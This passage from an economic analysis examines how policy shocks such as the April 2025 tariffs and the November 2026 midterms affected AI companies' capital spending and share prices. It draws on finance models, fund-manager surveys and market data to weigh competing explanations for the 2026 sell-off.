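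Baker and colleagues extended their index back to 1900, using six newspapers, and found that policy uncertainty rose dramatically in the 1930s. The rise began in late 1931, two years into the economic collapse and more than a year before Roosevelt replaced Herbert Hoover as president. At least at first, the Depression probably caused much of the uncertainty by pushing both presidents to adopt a series of new policies.

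Critics of Higgs's account have a simpler explanation for the weak investment, which is that companies had idle factories and too few customers, so they had little reason to build more whatever they thought of Roosevelt. Christina Romer argued in *What Ended the Great Depression?* (1992) that a growing money supply drove the recovery, and found that output grew by more than 8% a year between 1933 and 1937, when much of the New Deal was already in place. Higgs's defenders can reply that companies could raise output by reopening old factories without risking money on new ones. Fear of the government and weak demand were both present for most of the decade, so their effects are hard to separate.

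Weak demand and policy uncertainty would be easier to tell apart as causes in AI. In 2026 customers were paying more for chips of every age. Weak demand would be a poor explanation if companies stopped building during such a shortage. If they stopped after rental prices had collapsed, it would be hard to blame policy uncertainty.

### What AI companies did in 2025

President Trump's tariff announcement of April 2, 2025 was a good test of whether AI companies would delay investing. Even after he exempted servers, the companies faced the threat of a tariff on chips for months.

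The hyperscalers kept or raised their spending plans. In February, Alphabet forecast about $75 billion in capital spending for the year. It repeated that figure in late April, then raised it to $85 billion in July and $91–93 billion in October. On April 30, Meta raised its forecast from $60–65 billion to $64–72 billion, citing more data centers for AI and higher expected hardware prices. Part of Meta's increase may therefore have bought no extra computing power. A policy that makes equipment more expensive can raise a company's capital spending if the company has decided to build anyway.

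National figures show the same resilience. Carpinelli and colleagues report that US investment in computers and related equipment grew at annualized rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025. These rates imply that companies were spending about 48% more on this equipment by the third quarter than at the end of 2024.

Some of the first quarter's growth may have come from companies buying early to avoid tariffs. But spending kept rising for two more quarters. If early buying had been the main reason, purchases should have fallen, since those companies would already have had the computers they needed. The server exemption surely helped, so 2025 is better evidence of how AI companies respond to a threatened tariff than of how they respond to one they have to pay.

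Private fixed investment outside technology, including housing and commercial buildings, shrank a little overall in each of the same quarters. Total private fixed investment grew at annual rates of 7.1%, 4.4% and 1%, but technology contributed slightly more than all of that growth each time. This is consistent with AI companies racing while others waited, but high interest rates could also explain weak construction.

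### Who has to race

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are probably the least able to wait, because a developer that delays its next model by a year could lose most of its sales to competitors.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have more choice. They can afford to leave a data center unfinished, and they can avoid a state with unpredictable rules by building in another. But they can't easily stop building everywhere, because a cloud customer who needs chips this year may sign a five-year contract with a rival. Meta raised its spending plans within a month of the tariff announcement, even though it has fewer cloud customers to lose. Its managers may worry more about falling behind in AI than about losing customers.

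CoreWeave must deliver what it has already sold, although it could stop signing new contracts. A property developer without a tenant has much more reason to wait. It can secure land and power cheaply, then put off the main expense until a tenant signs.

The race depends on each company expecting the others to continue. Suppose a company has three rivals, and waiting would lose it 8% of its data center's value to each rival that keeps building. If all three build, it would lose 24%, which is above the 21% threshold, so it builds too. If one rival stops, the loss falls to 16%, and waiting becomes the better choice. The remaining companies can reason the same way, so one pause could lead to several others.

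This makes the hyperscalers' steady spending in 2025 less reassuring than it looks. A policy shock might end the boom by giving just one large builder its own reason to stop. The effect would be weaker if that builder's customers moved to the companies still building, since each of those companies would then have more to gain by continuing.

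## How investors revise their expectations after a policy shock

Companies that decide to keep building still need investors' support, and investors can change their minds much faster than the companies can. A share price can fall 10% overnight. Whether it stays down depends largely on how long investors expect the new policy to last, which they usually have to guess.

### Lower income or a higher discount rate

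After a policy shock, investors may expect a company to earn less, or they may demand a higher return for holding its shares. The growing company in the seizure calculation pays its owners 1 next year and 4% more each year after that, so it is worth 25 at a discount rate of 8%. If a new tax permanently takes a tenth of its income, its value falls by a tenth, to 22.5. If its income is safe but nervous investors demand 9%, its value falls by a fifth, to 20, the same as with a 1% yearly chance of seizure.

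The tax has permanently reduced the owner's wealth by a tenth. The higher discount rate has reduced it by more, but the company's payments haven't changed, so she now earns 9% a year instead of 8%. If she reinvests the payments, she catches up with where she would have been after about 24 years. The economists John Campbell and Tuomo Vuolteenaho argued in 2004 that long-term investors should therefore fear bad news about income more than an equally large fall caused by a higher discount rate. Like the risk of seizure, a higher discount rate does far less harm to a five-year cluster than to the shares of a growing company.

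### Guessing whether a policy will last

Imagine a share that is worth 100 before a shock. It will be worth 60 if the policy lasts and 95 if the government soon reverses it, since some of the damage is already done. Investors who see a 20% chance that the policy lasts will pay

0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 95 = 88

A week later the government grants a broad exemption, investors cut that chance to 5%, and the price returns to about 93. The investors may have been right both times, with better information the second time, even though the price moves look like a panic followed by a relief rally.

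The exemption has to be strong evidence to change the odds that much. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, investors should lower the chance that the government keeps the policy from 20% to 5% only if a government that is about to back down is nearly five times as likely to grant the exemption as one that means to keep the policy. A friendly remark from the president wouldn't be enough, because he might make it in either case.

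Investors also learn when a policy isn't reversed. Say the 80% chance of a reversal is spread evenly over the next four months. Each month that passes without one makes it more likely that the policy is permanent.

| Months without a reversal | Chance that the policy lasts | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 88.0 |
| 1 | 25% | 86.3 |
| 2 | 33% | 83.3 |
| 3 | 50% | 77.5 |
| 4 | 100% | 60.0 |

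The price falls slightly at first and then collapses, even though the government has announced nothing new since the first day. The pause on data center approvals in Texas could affect prices in the same way, because it might end within weeks or last until August 2027.

Even afterwards, it is hard to prove that investors overreacted to a policy shock. If they correctly gave each of ten policies a 20% chance of becoming permanent, and the outcomes were independent, the government would still reverse all ten about 11% of the time. The investors' estimates might then look far too pessimistic even though they were right.

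### Why policy changes tend to lower prices

In *Uncertainty about Government Policy and Stock Prices*, Pastor and Veronesi (2010) model a government and investors who don't know exactly how a policy affects profits. Both learn by watching companies' results. The government drops a policy if it seems bad enough for business, or if the political gain from dropping it is large enough.

A policy change usually raises expected profits, which raises share prices. But investors have had years to learn what the old policy does and know much less about its replacement, so the discount rate also rises, which lowers share prices. Pastor and Veronesi proved that in their model, share prices fall on average when the government announces a policy change.

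Share prices react more to bad policy news than to good partly because investors see the good changes coming. If a reform would raise a share from 100 to 110 and investors are already 90% sure of it, the share trades at 109 and the announcement adds only 1. If a restriction would lower the share from 100 to 80 and investors see a 10% chance of it, the share trades at 98 and the announcement lowers it by 18. Paying 98 was still reasonable, because there was a 90% chance that the government would leave the rules alone and the share would rise to 100.

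Share prices in the model fall more when a policy change follows a short or shallow downturn, because the old policy seemed to be working and investors had less reason to expect a new one. By that logic, restrictions on data centers should hurt share prices more during a boom than in a slump. In one extension of the model, companies also respond to uncertainty about the government by investing less and holding cash.

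The model fits some AI policies better than others. It assumes that the government wants roughly what investors want and departs from this at random. This fairly describes a president who likes high share prices and sometimes announces tariffs, but not a governor who won an election by promising a moratorium.

Frequent changes also keep investors from learning much about any one policy. Nvidia's shareholders had barely begun to learn what the 15% arrangement for Chinese sales was worth when the government replaced it with different terms. After enough changes, investors may learn more about how the government tends to act than about the effect of any particular rule.

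### Government help as insurance

Investors know that governments often change policy when things go badly. *Political Uncertainty and Risk Premia* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2011) compares this tendency to a put option, which lets its owner sell at a fixed price however far the market falls. Because the government will probably replace a ruinous policy, investors expect to bear the loss for only a short time, which makes them willing to pay more for shares.

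The insurance is worth less if investors don't know which policy will replace the current one. They then demand an extra return, which Pastor and Veronesi call the political risk premium. They can't avoid the risk by owning many companies, because political news moves all the share prices at once. With the illustrative numbers Pastor and Veronesi chose, the correlation between any two companies' shares is 43% when conditions are very good and 78% when they are very bad.

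The premium is about 3% a year in bad conditions in Pastor and Veronesi's basic model and 1.3% in a more realistic version. They point out that neither number is an estimate from data. But even 1.3 points would take a quarter off the value of the growing company if investors expected the premium to last forever. If investors expected the government to settle the matter within a year, it would take off only about 1%.

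In the basic model, the political risk premium nearly disappears when the economy is doing well, because a government has little reason to replace a policy that is working. The American economy grew fast in the third quarter of 2026, so according to the model, political news should hardly have affected AI shares that fall. It did affect them, probably because letting companies build data centers freely was working for investors but not for voters, who were about to choose new governors and legislators.

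The same political news can also be good or bad depending on what the government might do instead. News that a governor has lost interest in a moratorium is good for a developer if the governor would instead charge a fee for power lines, but bad if she would ban data centers altogether.

Investors have some historical reason to expect help from policymakers when markets fall. In *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (2021), Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom, Steven Davis and Marco Sammon collected about 6,200 unusually large daily jumps, up or down, in 16 national stock markets and checked how the next day's newspapers explained them. In every country, journalists attributed a larger share of upward jumps than downward jumps to policy news. They also attributed upward jumps to policy more often when the market had done badly in the preceding three months.

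Journalists can be wrong about why a market moved, especially when they have to explain it by the next morning. The policy news was mainly about monetary policy and government spending. An interest rate cut helps almost every company, but it doesn't help a company get a building permit.

### When doubters sell together

Many investors may think AI shares are too expensive and hold them anyway. Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier explained in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003) why this can be rational. In their model, professional investors discover one after another that a price has risen above what the asset is worth, but none of them knows how many others have noticed. The bubble bursts when enough of them sell. An investor who sells alone merely misses the gains that the others go on making, so each tries to stay in until just before the crash. Such an investor should sell when

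chance of a crash this month × size of the bubble > extra gain from staying another month

If a share trades at 100, of which 40 is a bubble, and gains 1.5 a month more than a safe investment, it pays to keep holding the share as long as the monthly chance of a crash is below 3.75%.

A public event can push many investors above that threshold on the same day. Everyone learns an election result at the same time and knows that everyone else has learned it. The result may contain little news about data centers, but an investor who expects others to treat it as a signal to sell has reason to sell before they do. Abreu and Brunnermeier concluded that such events can move prices much more than the information they contain justifies. If too few investors sell, the price recovers, and those who stayed in feel safer.

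A policy shock that ends a boom in this way is a trigger and not a cause.

Many fund managers had doubts about AI investment before the midterms. Bloomberg's *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High* (2026) described an earlier survey in which about 35% of them said companies were investing too much. *BofA Survey Sounds "Crowding Alarm"* (2026), from the Chinese financial site JRJ, reported that in the October edition about 45% expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not. Yet the managers were more heavily invested in technology than at any time since August 2020. JRJ also cited Goldman Sachs data showing that hedge funds had been selling technology shares in general while raising the seven biggest companies' share of their American holdings from 14% in June to a record 22%.

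This is roughly how investors riding a bubble would behave. But a manager who expects a bubble next year may think shares are fairly priced today, and the managers who held the most technology stock may not have been the ones who expected a bubble.

Some investors reason less carefully than those in these models. In *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (2014), Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer compared six sources of data on investors' expectations for the US stock market between 1963 and 2011. Investors expected high returns after prices had risen and low ones after prices had fallen. They were usually wrong, since returns tended to be poor when expectations were high.

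These investors, known as extrapolators, make a policy shock look bigger than it is. In the earlier example, the policy justifies a fall from 100 to 88. Extrapolators see the fall, expect another and sell, which might push the price down to 80. When the price begins to recover, they buy. A rebound can therefore come from good policy news, the end of an overreaction, or both. If prices recover before anyone has learned anything new about the policy, overreaction is the more likely explanation.

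### Betting that the government will back down

In May 2025, after President Trump had made and dropped several tariff threats, the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong described a "TACO" trade, short for "Trump always chickens out". The trade was to buy shares when the president announced something alarming and sell them when he withdrew it.

This bet gets worse as more investors make it. In the example above, someone who buys at 88 gains 8% if the government backs down and loses 32% if it doesn't. Once most investors expect a reversal, the share falls only to about 93. A buyer at that price stands to gain 2% or lose 36%, like someone selling insurance against a lasting policy for a small premium.

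If investors are confident that the government will reverse a policy, they may also make a reversal less likely, because a government that backs down only when share prices fall has no reason to act if they hold up. Suppose it will withdraw the policy only if the price drops below 85. If everyone is sure of a withdrawal, the price stays near 95 and the government keeps the policy. If everyone is sure the policy will last, the price falls to 60 and the government withdraws it, so investors are wrong in both cases.

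The price that avoids this contradiction is about 85, where the government might either keep the policy or drop it. Investors who pay 85 see a 29% chance that the policy lasts. They can't safely become more confident of a reversal, because a higher price would remove the government's reason to give in. Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott studied the general problem in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010). When officials or directors use a market price to decide whether to step in, traders anticipate the intervention, and the officials learn less from the price about how bad things are.

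The effect is probably weaker in practice because governments respond to more than share prices. A president may withdraw a tariff because bond yields are rising or because companies complain in private. But the effect still suggests that it is dangerous to count on another withdrawal after a long run of them, if that run leads investors to stay calm when a worse policy arrives.

The bet that policy shocks will soon pass also depends mostly on the president. A president who cares about the stock market can quickly undo a federal tariff. But a county commissioner in Texas has little reason to care about Nvidia's share price, and Governor-elect Hinojosa won by promising the kind of policy that investors disliked. Investors who learned from 2025 to expect policy shocks to pass quickly would have been wrong to expect the same of state moratoria.

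### What fund managers expected in late 2026

Bank of America surveys professional fund managers every month about what they own and what worries them. The Reuters report *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026) gives the main results for November. The share of managers holding more technology than their benchmark, minus the share holding less, fell from 37% to 12%, the biggest monthly drop since June 2006. A record 38% said companies were investing too much, and 52% expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 3% predicted a recession.

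The table compares these results with earlier ones. The August figures come from *Investors shrug off AI fears and turn bullish in August* (Jones, 2026). Most of the September figures come from *BofA Fund Manager Survey* (Bu, 2026), on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, but the number of managers comes from *BofA, sentiment gestori in calo*, by the Italian news agency Teleborsa. JRJ covered October, and *Bank of America* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, compared October with November. A tail risk is an unlikely event that would cause very large losses.

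| | August | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net overweight in technology | – | 30% | 37% | 12% |
| Net overweight in shares generally | 56% | 49% | 44% | 41% |
| Expect a hyperscaler to announce a spending cut | 21% (in 2026) | 14% (in 2026) | 30% (within six months) | 52% (within six months) |
| Main tail risk is an AI bubble | 32% | 28% | 23% | 34% |
| Main tail risk is a disorderly rise in bond yields | 27% | 33% | 31% | 13% |
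| Cash held | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Managers answering | 180 | 170 | 161 | 169 |

The managers turned against technology shares in November but not against shares in general. Their overweight in all shares fell by three points, and they held less cash than in October. If they had become more afraid of political risk everywhere, they would probably have sold other shares too. They seem to have revised their view of what AI companies would earn, or to have demanded a higher return from AI companies alone.

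In September, 45% of managers thought that bond yields would rise and stocks would fall if Democrats won both houses of Congress. Democrats did win both, but the share of managers who feared a surge in yields then dropped from 31% to 13%. After the election, they worried instead about spending on data centers.

The 52% figure is weak evidence that the boom is expected to end, because the question was only whether at least one hyperscaler would announce a cut. If each of the four largest independently had a 16% chance of announcing one, the chance of at least one cut would be 50%. And if a company with a quarter of the group's spending cut its budget by 10%, the group's total would fall by 2.5%.

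A yes-or-no question can also make a small change of mind look large. A manager who raised her estimate of the chance of a cut from 45% in October to 55% in November would change her answer from no to yes. Roughly 40 more managers expected a cut in November than in October.

Chance alone can't easily explain the increase from 30% to 52%. With random samples of this size, the change would have a margin of error of about 10 points. But managers choose whether to answer, so the samples aren't random. Those who answered the November questions managed $461 billion, less than a third of what Anthropic was worth when it sold shares to the public that month. Their answers are a useful sign of what professionals think, but the group is too small to bring down AI shares by selling its own.

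The net overweight also doesn't measure how much anyone sold. It would fall from 37% to 12% if a quarter of the managers cut their holdings from slightly above their benchmark to exactly match it.

The timing also makes the cause hard to identify. The managers answered between November 6 and 12, according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026). By then they knew the election results and how AI shares had moved since. Some may have been reacting to the vote, and others to the fall in prices, like the investors Greenwood and Shleifer studied.

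Bank of America treats the survey partly as a contrarian indicator. Its strategists noted that the best times to buy technology shares had come when managers held less of them than their benchmark, as the hedge fund site HedgeCo reported in *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). In November, managers still held more than their benchmark. The survey may itself have some influence, because a manager who privately doubts the boom can learn from it that many others do too. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, sellers wait for this kind of public information.

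### From share prices to spending

Lower share prices don't stop construction by themselves. The US stock market fell by more than a fifth on one day in October 1987, but American companies invested more in 1988 than in 1987. A fall in AI shares would end the boom only if it made it harder or less attractive for companies to keep spending.

Lower investor expectations affect the AI boom most directly by making it more expensive for companies to raise money. If CoreWeave's share price were 30% lower, it would have to sell 43% more shares to raise the same amount, which its existing shareholders would dislike. Lenders would also worry, because a company with a low share price has trouble raising cash to repay them. Developers such as OpenAI, which rely heavily on selling shares, are in a similar position.

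The hyperscalers are much less exposed. An extra percentage point of interest on $200 billion of borrowing would cost them $2 billion a year, or 0.25% of what they spend. Still, 38% of managers in the November survey named the hyperscalers' bonds as the most likely source of a credit event (a default or something close to it), while 30% named private lending. The hyperscalers' spending had been the most common answer since the summer, so this worry predates the midterms.

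Malcolm Baker, Jeremy Stein and Jeffrey Wurgler found a similar divide among American companies in *When Does the Market Matter?* (2003). They ranked companies by how much they seemed to depend on selling shares to fund new investment. Investment by the most dependent fifth was almost three times as sensitive to share prices as investment by the least dependent fifth. A sell-off should therefore slow the AI cloud companies and the developers well before it slows Microsoft.

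Staff also cost more when shares fall. An engineer whose employer promised her 2,000 shares at $100 expects $200,000. If the price drops to $70, her shares are worth $60,000 less, and a rival may offer to make up the difference. Her employer can give her more shares, which dilutes everyone else's, or pay her cash that could have gone to data centers. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft recorded roughly $70 billion of pay in shares in 2024, according to their annual reports. Replacing 30% of that with cash would cost about $21 billion, less than 3% of the hyperscalers' planned spending for 2026. The burden would be heavier for a young company that pays mostly in shares. But if every AI company's shares fell together, rivals would have less to offer, and fewer engineers would leave.

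Shareholders can also ask companies to stop the spending. In November, only 16% of the fund managers surveyed wanted companies to invest more, the lowest share since May 2020. Kommersant reported that 42% preferred stronger balance sheets and 33% payouts to shareholders.

In 2022 and early 2023, Meta cut its staff and spending plans under pressure from investors that no government had caused. Its shares had lost more than three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022, as investors tired of its spending on virtual reality and data centers. In October 2022 the investor Brad Gerstner published an open letter asking Meta to cut its staff by a fifth and its capital spending by at least $5 billion a year. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so investors could not force him to agree. Yet within weeks the company announced 11,000 layoffs, and by February 2023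 it had lowered its forecast for that year's capital spending from $34–39 billion to $30–33 billion.

Meta's shares rose by more than 20% the day after it published the lower spending forecast, along with good results and a share buyback plan. A hyperscaler's share price may therefore rise when it cuts spending. But the cut would reduce income for Nvidia and other suppliers, and their shares would fall.

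Whether a sell-off feeds on itself depends on how strongly spending and share prices affect each other. Assume that each 1% cut in spending lowers AI share prices by 1%. If a 10% fall in share prices makes companies cut spending by 2%, that cut lowers share prices by another 2%, which leads to a further small cut, and so on. The total fall in share prices is

10% ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 12.5%

and spending ends up 2.5% lower. If companies react four times as strongly, the total fall is 10% ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50%, and spending drops by 40%.

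The hyperscalers kept or raised their spending plans after the April 2025 sell-off, which suggests that their reaction to a policy shock would be weak. They would react strongly only if they came to depend on outside money as much as CoreWeave does or, the more likely danger, started copying one another's cuts.

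## Two political shocks to AI shares: April 2025 and November 2026

AI shares have twice fallen steeply within days of political news, after President Trump's tariff announcement in April 2025 and after the midterm elections in November 2026. Trump suspended most of the tariffs after a week. Because an election result cannot be suspended, investors in 2026 had less reason to expect a quick reversal.

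### The tariffs of April 2025

Trump announced the tariffs on April 2, after the stock market had closed. Over the next four trading days, the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, fell 12.1%. The Nasdaq composite, which gives technology companies more weight, fell 13.3%.

Nvidia fell 12.8%, about as much as the market. Apple, which relied on factories in China to assemble most of its iPhones, fell 23%. Investors were worried about importers in general, and AI companies didn't stand out.

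Nvidia's shares were already 26% below their January record at the start of April, partly because the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released a strong model that seemed to have cost little to train. The shares fell 17% on January 27, 2025 alone, with no government decision involved.

On April 9, Trump suspended most of the higher tariffs for 90 days, though he raised the rate on Chinese goods. The S&P 500 rose 9.5% that day and regained 69% of what it had lost since the announcement. Nvidia rose 18.7%. The S&P 500 was back above its April 2 level by May 2. Nvidia set a record on June 25, and both indexes set records on June 27, less than three months after the announcement.

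Share prices fell when the tariffs were announced in April 2025 and jumped within hours of their suspension, so the tariffs almost certainly caused both moves. But the worst of the shock lasted only a week, which is too short to show how companies would respond if their shares stayed down.

### October to December 2026

The 2026 sell-off was longer and much messier. The table gives closing prices for the main dates. Several come from the November 19 and 25 reports in ABC News' daily series *How major US stock indexes fared* (2026). Prices marked "about" are calculated from reported percentage changes.

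| Date | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 6 | about 7,817 | – | Record for the S&P 500 |
| November 3 | about 7,567 | – | Election Day |
| November 4 | 7,689 | about 25,730 | Shares rise after the Democratic victory |
| November 5 | about 7,350 | about 24,314 | AI shares plunge |
| November 13 | 7,562 | 25,136 | Day after Nvidia's chief executive resigns |
| November 19 | 7,176 | 23,879 | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
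| November 20 | 6,910 | 22,618 | Lowest close |
| November 23 | about 7,250 | about 24,090 | Nvidia reinstates its chief executive |
| November 27 | 7,298 | 24,130 | Rebound after Thanksgiving |
| December 4 | 7,297 | 24,187 | AI shares fall after news about OpenAI's revenue |

The slide began four weeks before the election. By October 14, the S&P 500 had fallen on five of the six trading days since its record high, according to the same ABC News series. On October 22, another drop in AI shares pulled the Nasdaq down 2.6%.

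The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, rose 3% on November 4, its best day after a midterm election in 44 years. Investors seemed to hope that a divided government would mean steadier policy, according to Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*. But on November 5, the Nasdaq fell 5.5% and the S&P 500 4.4%, the worst day for both since April 2025.

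Shares recovered quickly, and by November 11 the S&P 500 had regained nearly all its losses from that sell-off (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*). CoreWeave rose 24.7% that day after announcing better results than analysts had expected.

On November 12 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The S&P 500 fell that day and on each of the next six trading days, closing on November 20 almost 12% below its record. Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23, and the S&P 500 rose about 5%, its best day since April 2025. By December 1 it was within 5.3% of its record, but it fell again later that week.

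The S&P 500 fell about 217 points in the two days after the election and regained about 212 over the next six trading days. It then lost 651 points in the week that ended on November 20. Most of the decline came after the market had largely recovered from its first reaction to the vote.

### Which companies fell after the vote

If investors feared limits on building data centers, shares in companies that supply new ones should have fallen the most. Shares in companies that already own many should have fallen little or even risen, because a shortage would let those companies charge more.

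Share moves on November 4 largely fit that pattern. The electricity generator Vistra fell 14%, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, fell 13%. Nvidia slipped 3%, while some of the largest technology companies rose. Gioino notes that smaller AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave also fell sharply. CoreWeave already owns many chips, but it has contracted for far more power than it is using, so it badly needs new sites to open.

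The next day, investors also sold shares in companies that own data centers. Mollman reported that the seven largest technology companies together lost about $1 trillion of market value. Shares in the memory chip maker Micron and Nvidia's rival AMD each fell about 17%.

| | November 4 | November 5 | Week to November 20 | December 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vistra | −14% | – | – | – |
| Vertiv | −13% | – | – | – |
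| Nvidia | −3% | −9% | −23% | −8% |
| AMD | – | −17% | −10% or more | −8% |
| Micron | – | −17% | −24% | −4% |
| S&P 500 | +1.6% | −4.4% | −8.6% | −1.5% |

The one-day delay weakens the case that the election caused the whole fall. Investors knew the results of the data center votes and the Texas governor's race by the morning of November 4, though they may have needed a day to work out what a governor can do.

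South Korea's main share index also fell 5.3% overnight, and Taiwan's fell 3.2%, before American markets opened. Qualcomm and Arm, two chip designers that depend heavily on phones, each fell about 11% on November 5 after weak technology earnings. Some investors who already doubted the boom may have sold because others did, as in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. The analyst Adam Crisafulli saw the fall as a reaction to growing "headline" risks around AI, according to CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026).

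Fear of limits on building best explains which shares fell on November 4, and it probably explains part of the market's move on November 5. It doesn't explain October well, unless investors were already selling because they expected Democrats to win. It also doesn't explain why shares had recovered by November 11, even though no politician had withdrawn a promise.

### Doubts about profits

News agencies disagreed about the cause. On December 1, the Associated Press' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026) attributed the plunge that began in early October mainly to worries that AI won't produce enough profit and productivity to justify the investment. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) attributed November's losses to interest rates and fear of tougher AI regulation after the Democratic victory. Both may be partly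 right, since Reuters was explaining only the November part of the decline.

The best evidence for the Associated Press' view came on December 4, when news reports said that OpenAI had ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal fourth-quarter target, which implies a target of about $62 billion. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) attributed the shortfall to a muted response to GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. A disappointing product is a commercial problem that OpenAI would have had regardless of who won the midterms.

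Investors reacted by selling shares in AI companies and little else. Nvidia and Broadcom, another chip company, each fell 7.8%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). The Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that CoreWeave was down 12% an hour before the close, but more S&P 500 stocks were rising than falling. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company and early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one session.

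Politics may have contributed to the fall that day too. Senators had questioned Huang the day before about how Nvidia's chips had reached China, and Nvidia was reportedly about to miss a deadline for filing its quarterly report. But Nvidia's problems can't explain why AMD fell slightly more.

On November 17 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier and well above the roughly $109 billion Wall Street expected, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026). That revenue is an expense for Nvidia's customers, so it doesn't refute the doubts about profits. If the hyperscalers never earn enough from their chips, Nvidia will still look extremely profitable until they stop buying.

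Investors were also still willing to pay a lot for an AI developer. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, November 19, while more than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 fell. The share sale came two weeks after the vote against data centers, so the buyers can't have thought the vote had ruined the business. But a company usually sells only a small part of its shares when it lists, and the first-day price depends on the most eager buyers. The following week the shares briefly traded below the sale price, at least 14% under their first close, though this didn't reduce the money Anthropic had raised.

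Doubts about profits fit the October slide and December 4 well, but they don't explain why Vistra and Vertiv fell so much more than Nvidia the day after the election.

### Interest rates and Nvidia's leadership

Throughout the sell-off, the Federal Reserve was expecting to raise interest rates. It kept its main rate at 3.75% to 4% in late October, but the minutes of that meeting, published on November 18, showed that almost all participants thought an increase in December would probably be appropriate. Higher rates raise the discount rate that investors apply to future profits, which lowers the value of companies whose profits lie far in the future.

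Interest rates can explain some of the falls. The fall on October 14 followed a report that inflation had accelerated. The fall on November 19, which hit nearly every kind of company, came a day after the Fed released its minutes.

Higher interest rates can't explain the two days that matter most here. Bond yields had dropped after the election and were steady early on November 5, according to the Associated Press' *AI stocks keep falling, as oil prices and bond yields steady* (2026). On December 4 the yield on ten-year government bonds fell from 5.08% to 5.02% while AI shares sank. Higher rates should also hurt small companies, which often depend on bank loans. Yet by November 25 the Russell 2000, an index of smaller American companies, was up 9% for the year, while the Nasdaq was up only 1.5%.

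Huang's resignation fits the timing of the worst week much better. Nvidia fell 23% that week, including almost 14% on November 20, despite good results, and jumped 33% when he came back. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* that the rebound on November 23 recovered about $3 trillion of the roughly $8 trillion that the S&P 500 had lost since its record high.

News about Huang's job can't explain all of these moves. If Nvidia made up 5% or 6% of the S&P 500 that morning, its own rise contributed less than two of the roughly five points the index gained. Micron, which Huang didn't run, also lost slightly more than Nvidia in the worst week. Investors may have taken Huang's departure as a sign of wider trouble, or they may have sold chip companies that week for several reasons, including the halt to Nvidia's H200 shipments to China.

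The leadership crisis was partly political. Its background was the government's enforcement of export controls, and the White House helped to end it. Trump told CNBC that he had "convinced" Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, and his communications director said the president was "totally involved". One of the largest daily gains of the year, on November 23, therefore followed a decision that the president says he brought about. That decision had nothing to do with data center permits, and investors who had sold because of the election learned nothing new about building limits that day.

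| Explanation | What it explains well | What it explains badly |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of building limits | Losers on November 4, part of November 5 | The October slide, the recovery by November 11 |
| Doubts about AI profits | The October slide, December 4 | Losses at power and equipment suppliers on November 4 |
| Interest rates | October 14, November 19 | November 5, December 4 |
| Nvidia's leadership | The week to November 20, November 23 | Everything before November 12 |

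### What happened to spending plans

If the midterms had damaged the boom itself, companies would probably have started cutting their 2027 plans. There is no public sign that any hyperscaler, AI cloud company or major developer did so between November 5 and December 5. A company could have cut its plans without announcing it, but evidence from suppliers suggests otherwise.

Two weeks after the election, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027, 12% more than in the quarter before and above the roughly $125 billion that analysts expected. Nvidia knows what its customers have ordered, so large-scale cancellations should have shown up in that forecast. South Korea's exports more than doubled from a year earlier to a record $121.6 billion in November, and computer chips made up much of the increase. Customers had probably ordered most of those chips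 before the vote, but they were still taking delivery.

CoreWeave came closest to changing its spending plans. When it reported results on November 10, it raised its 2026 revenue forecast to between $13 billion and $13.3 billion and still planned capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion for the year. But its decision to avoid new unsecured debt and rely more on prepayments could limit its spending in 2027 if customers won't pay early.

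CoreWeave's troubles with lenders began before the election, though. *Nvidia's "Own Son" Beats Forecasts After Falling by a Third* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, reported that a CoreWeave co-founder had alarmed investors in October by describing the company's borrowing plans. In the third quarter, net interest expense of $846 million helped turn CoreWeave's operating profit into a loss of $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). CoreWeave would therefore have had reason to borrow less even if voters had supported data centers.

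OpenAI may have a stronger reason to cut spending. It has promised to pay for a great deal of computing power, and its revenue stopped growing for two months. If it scales back in 2027, weak sales will be a more likely explanation than the midterms.

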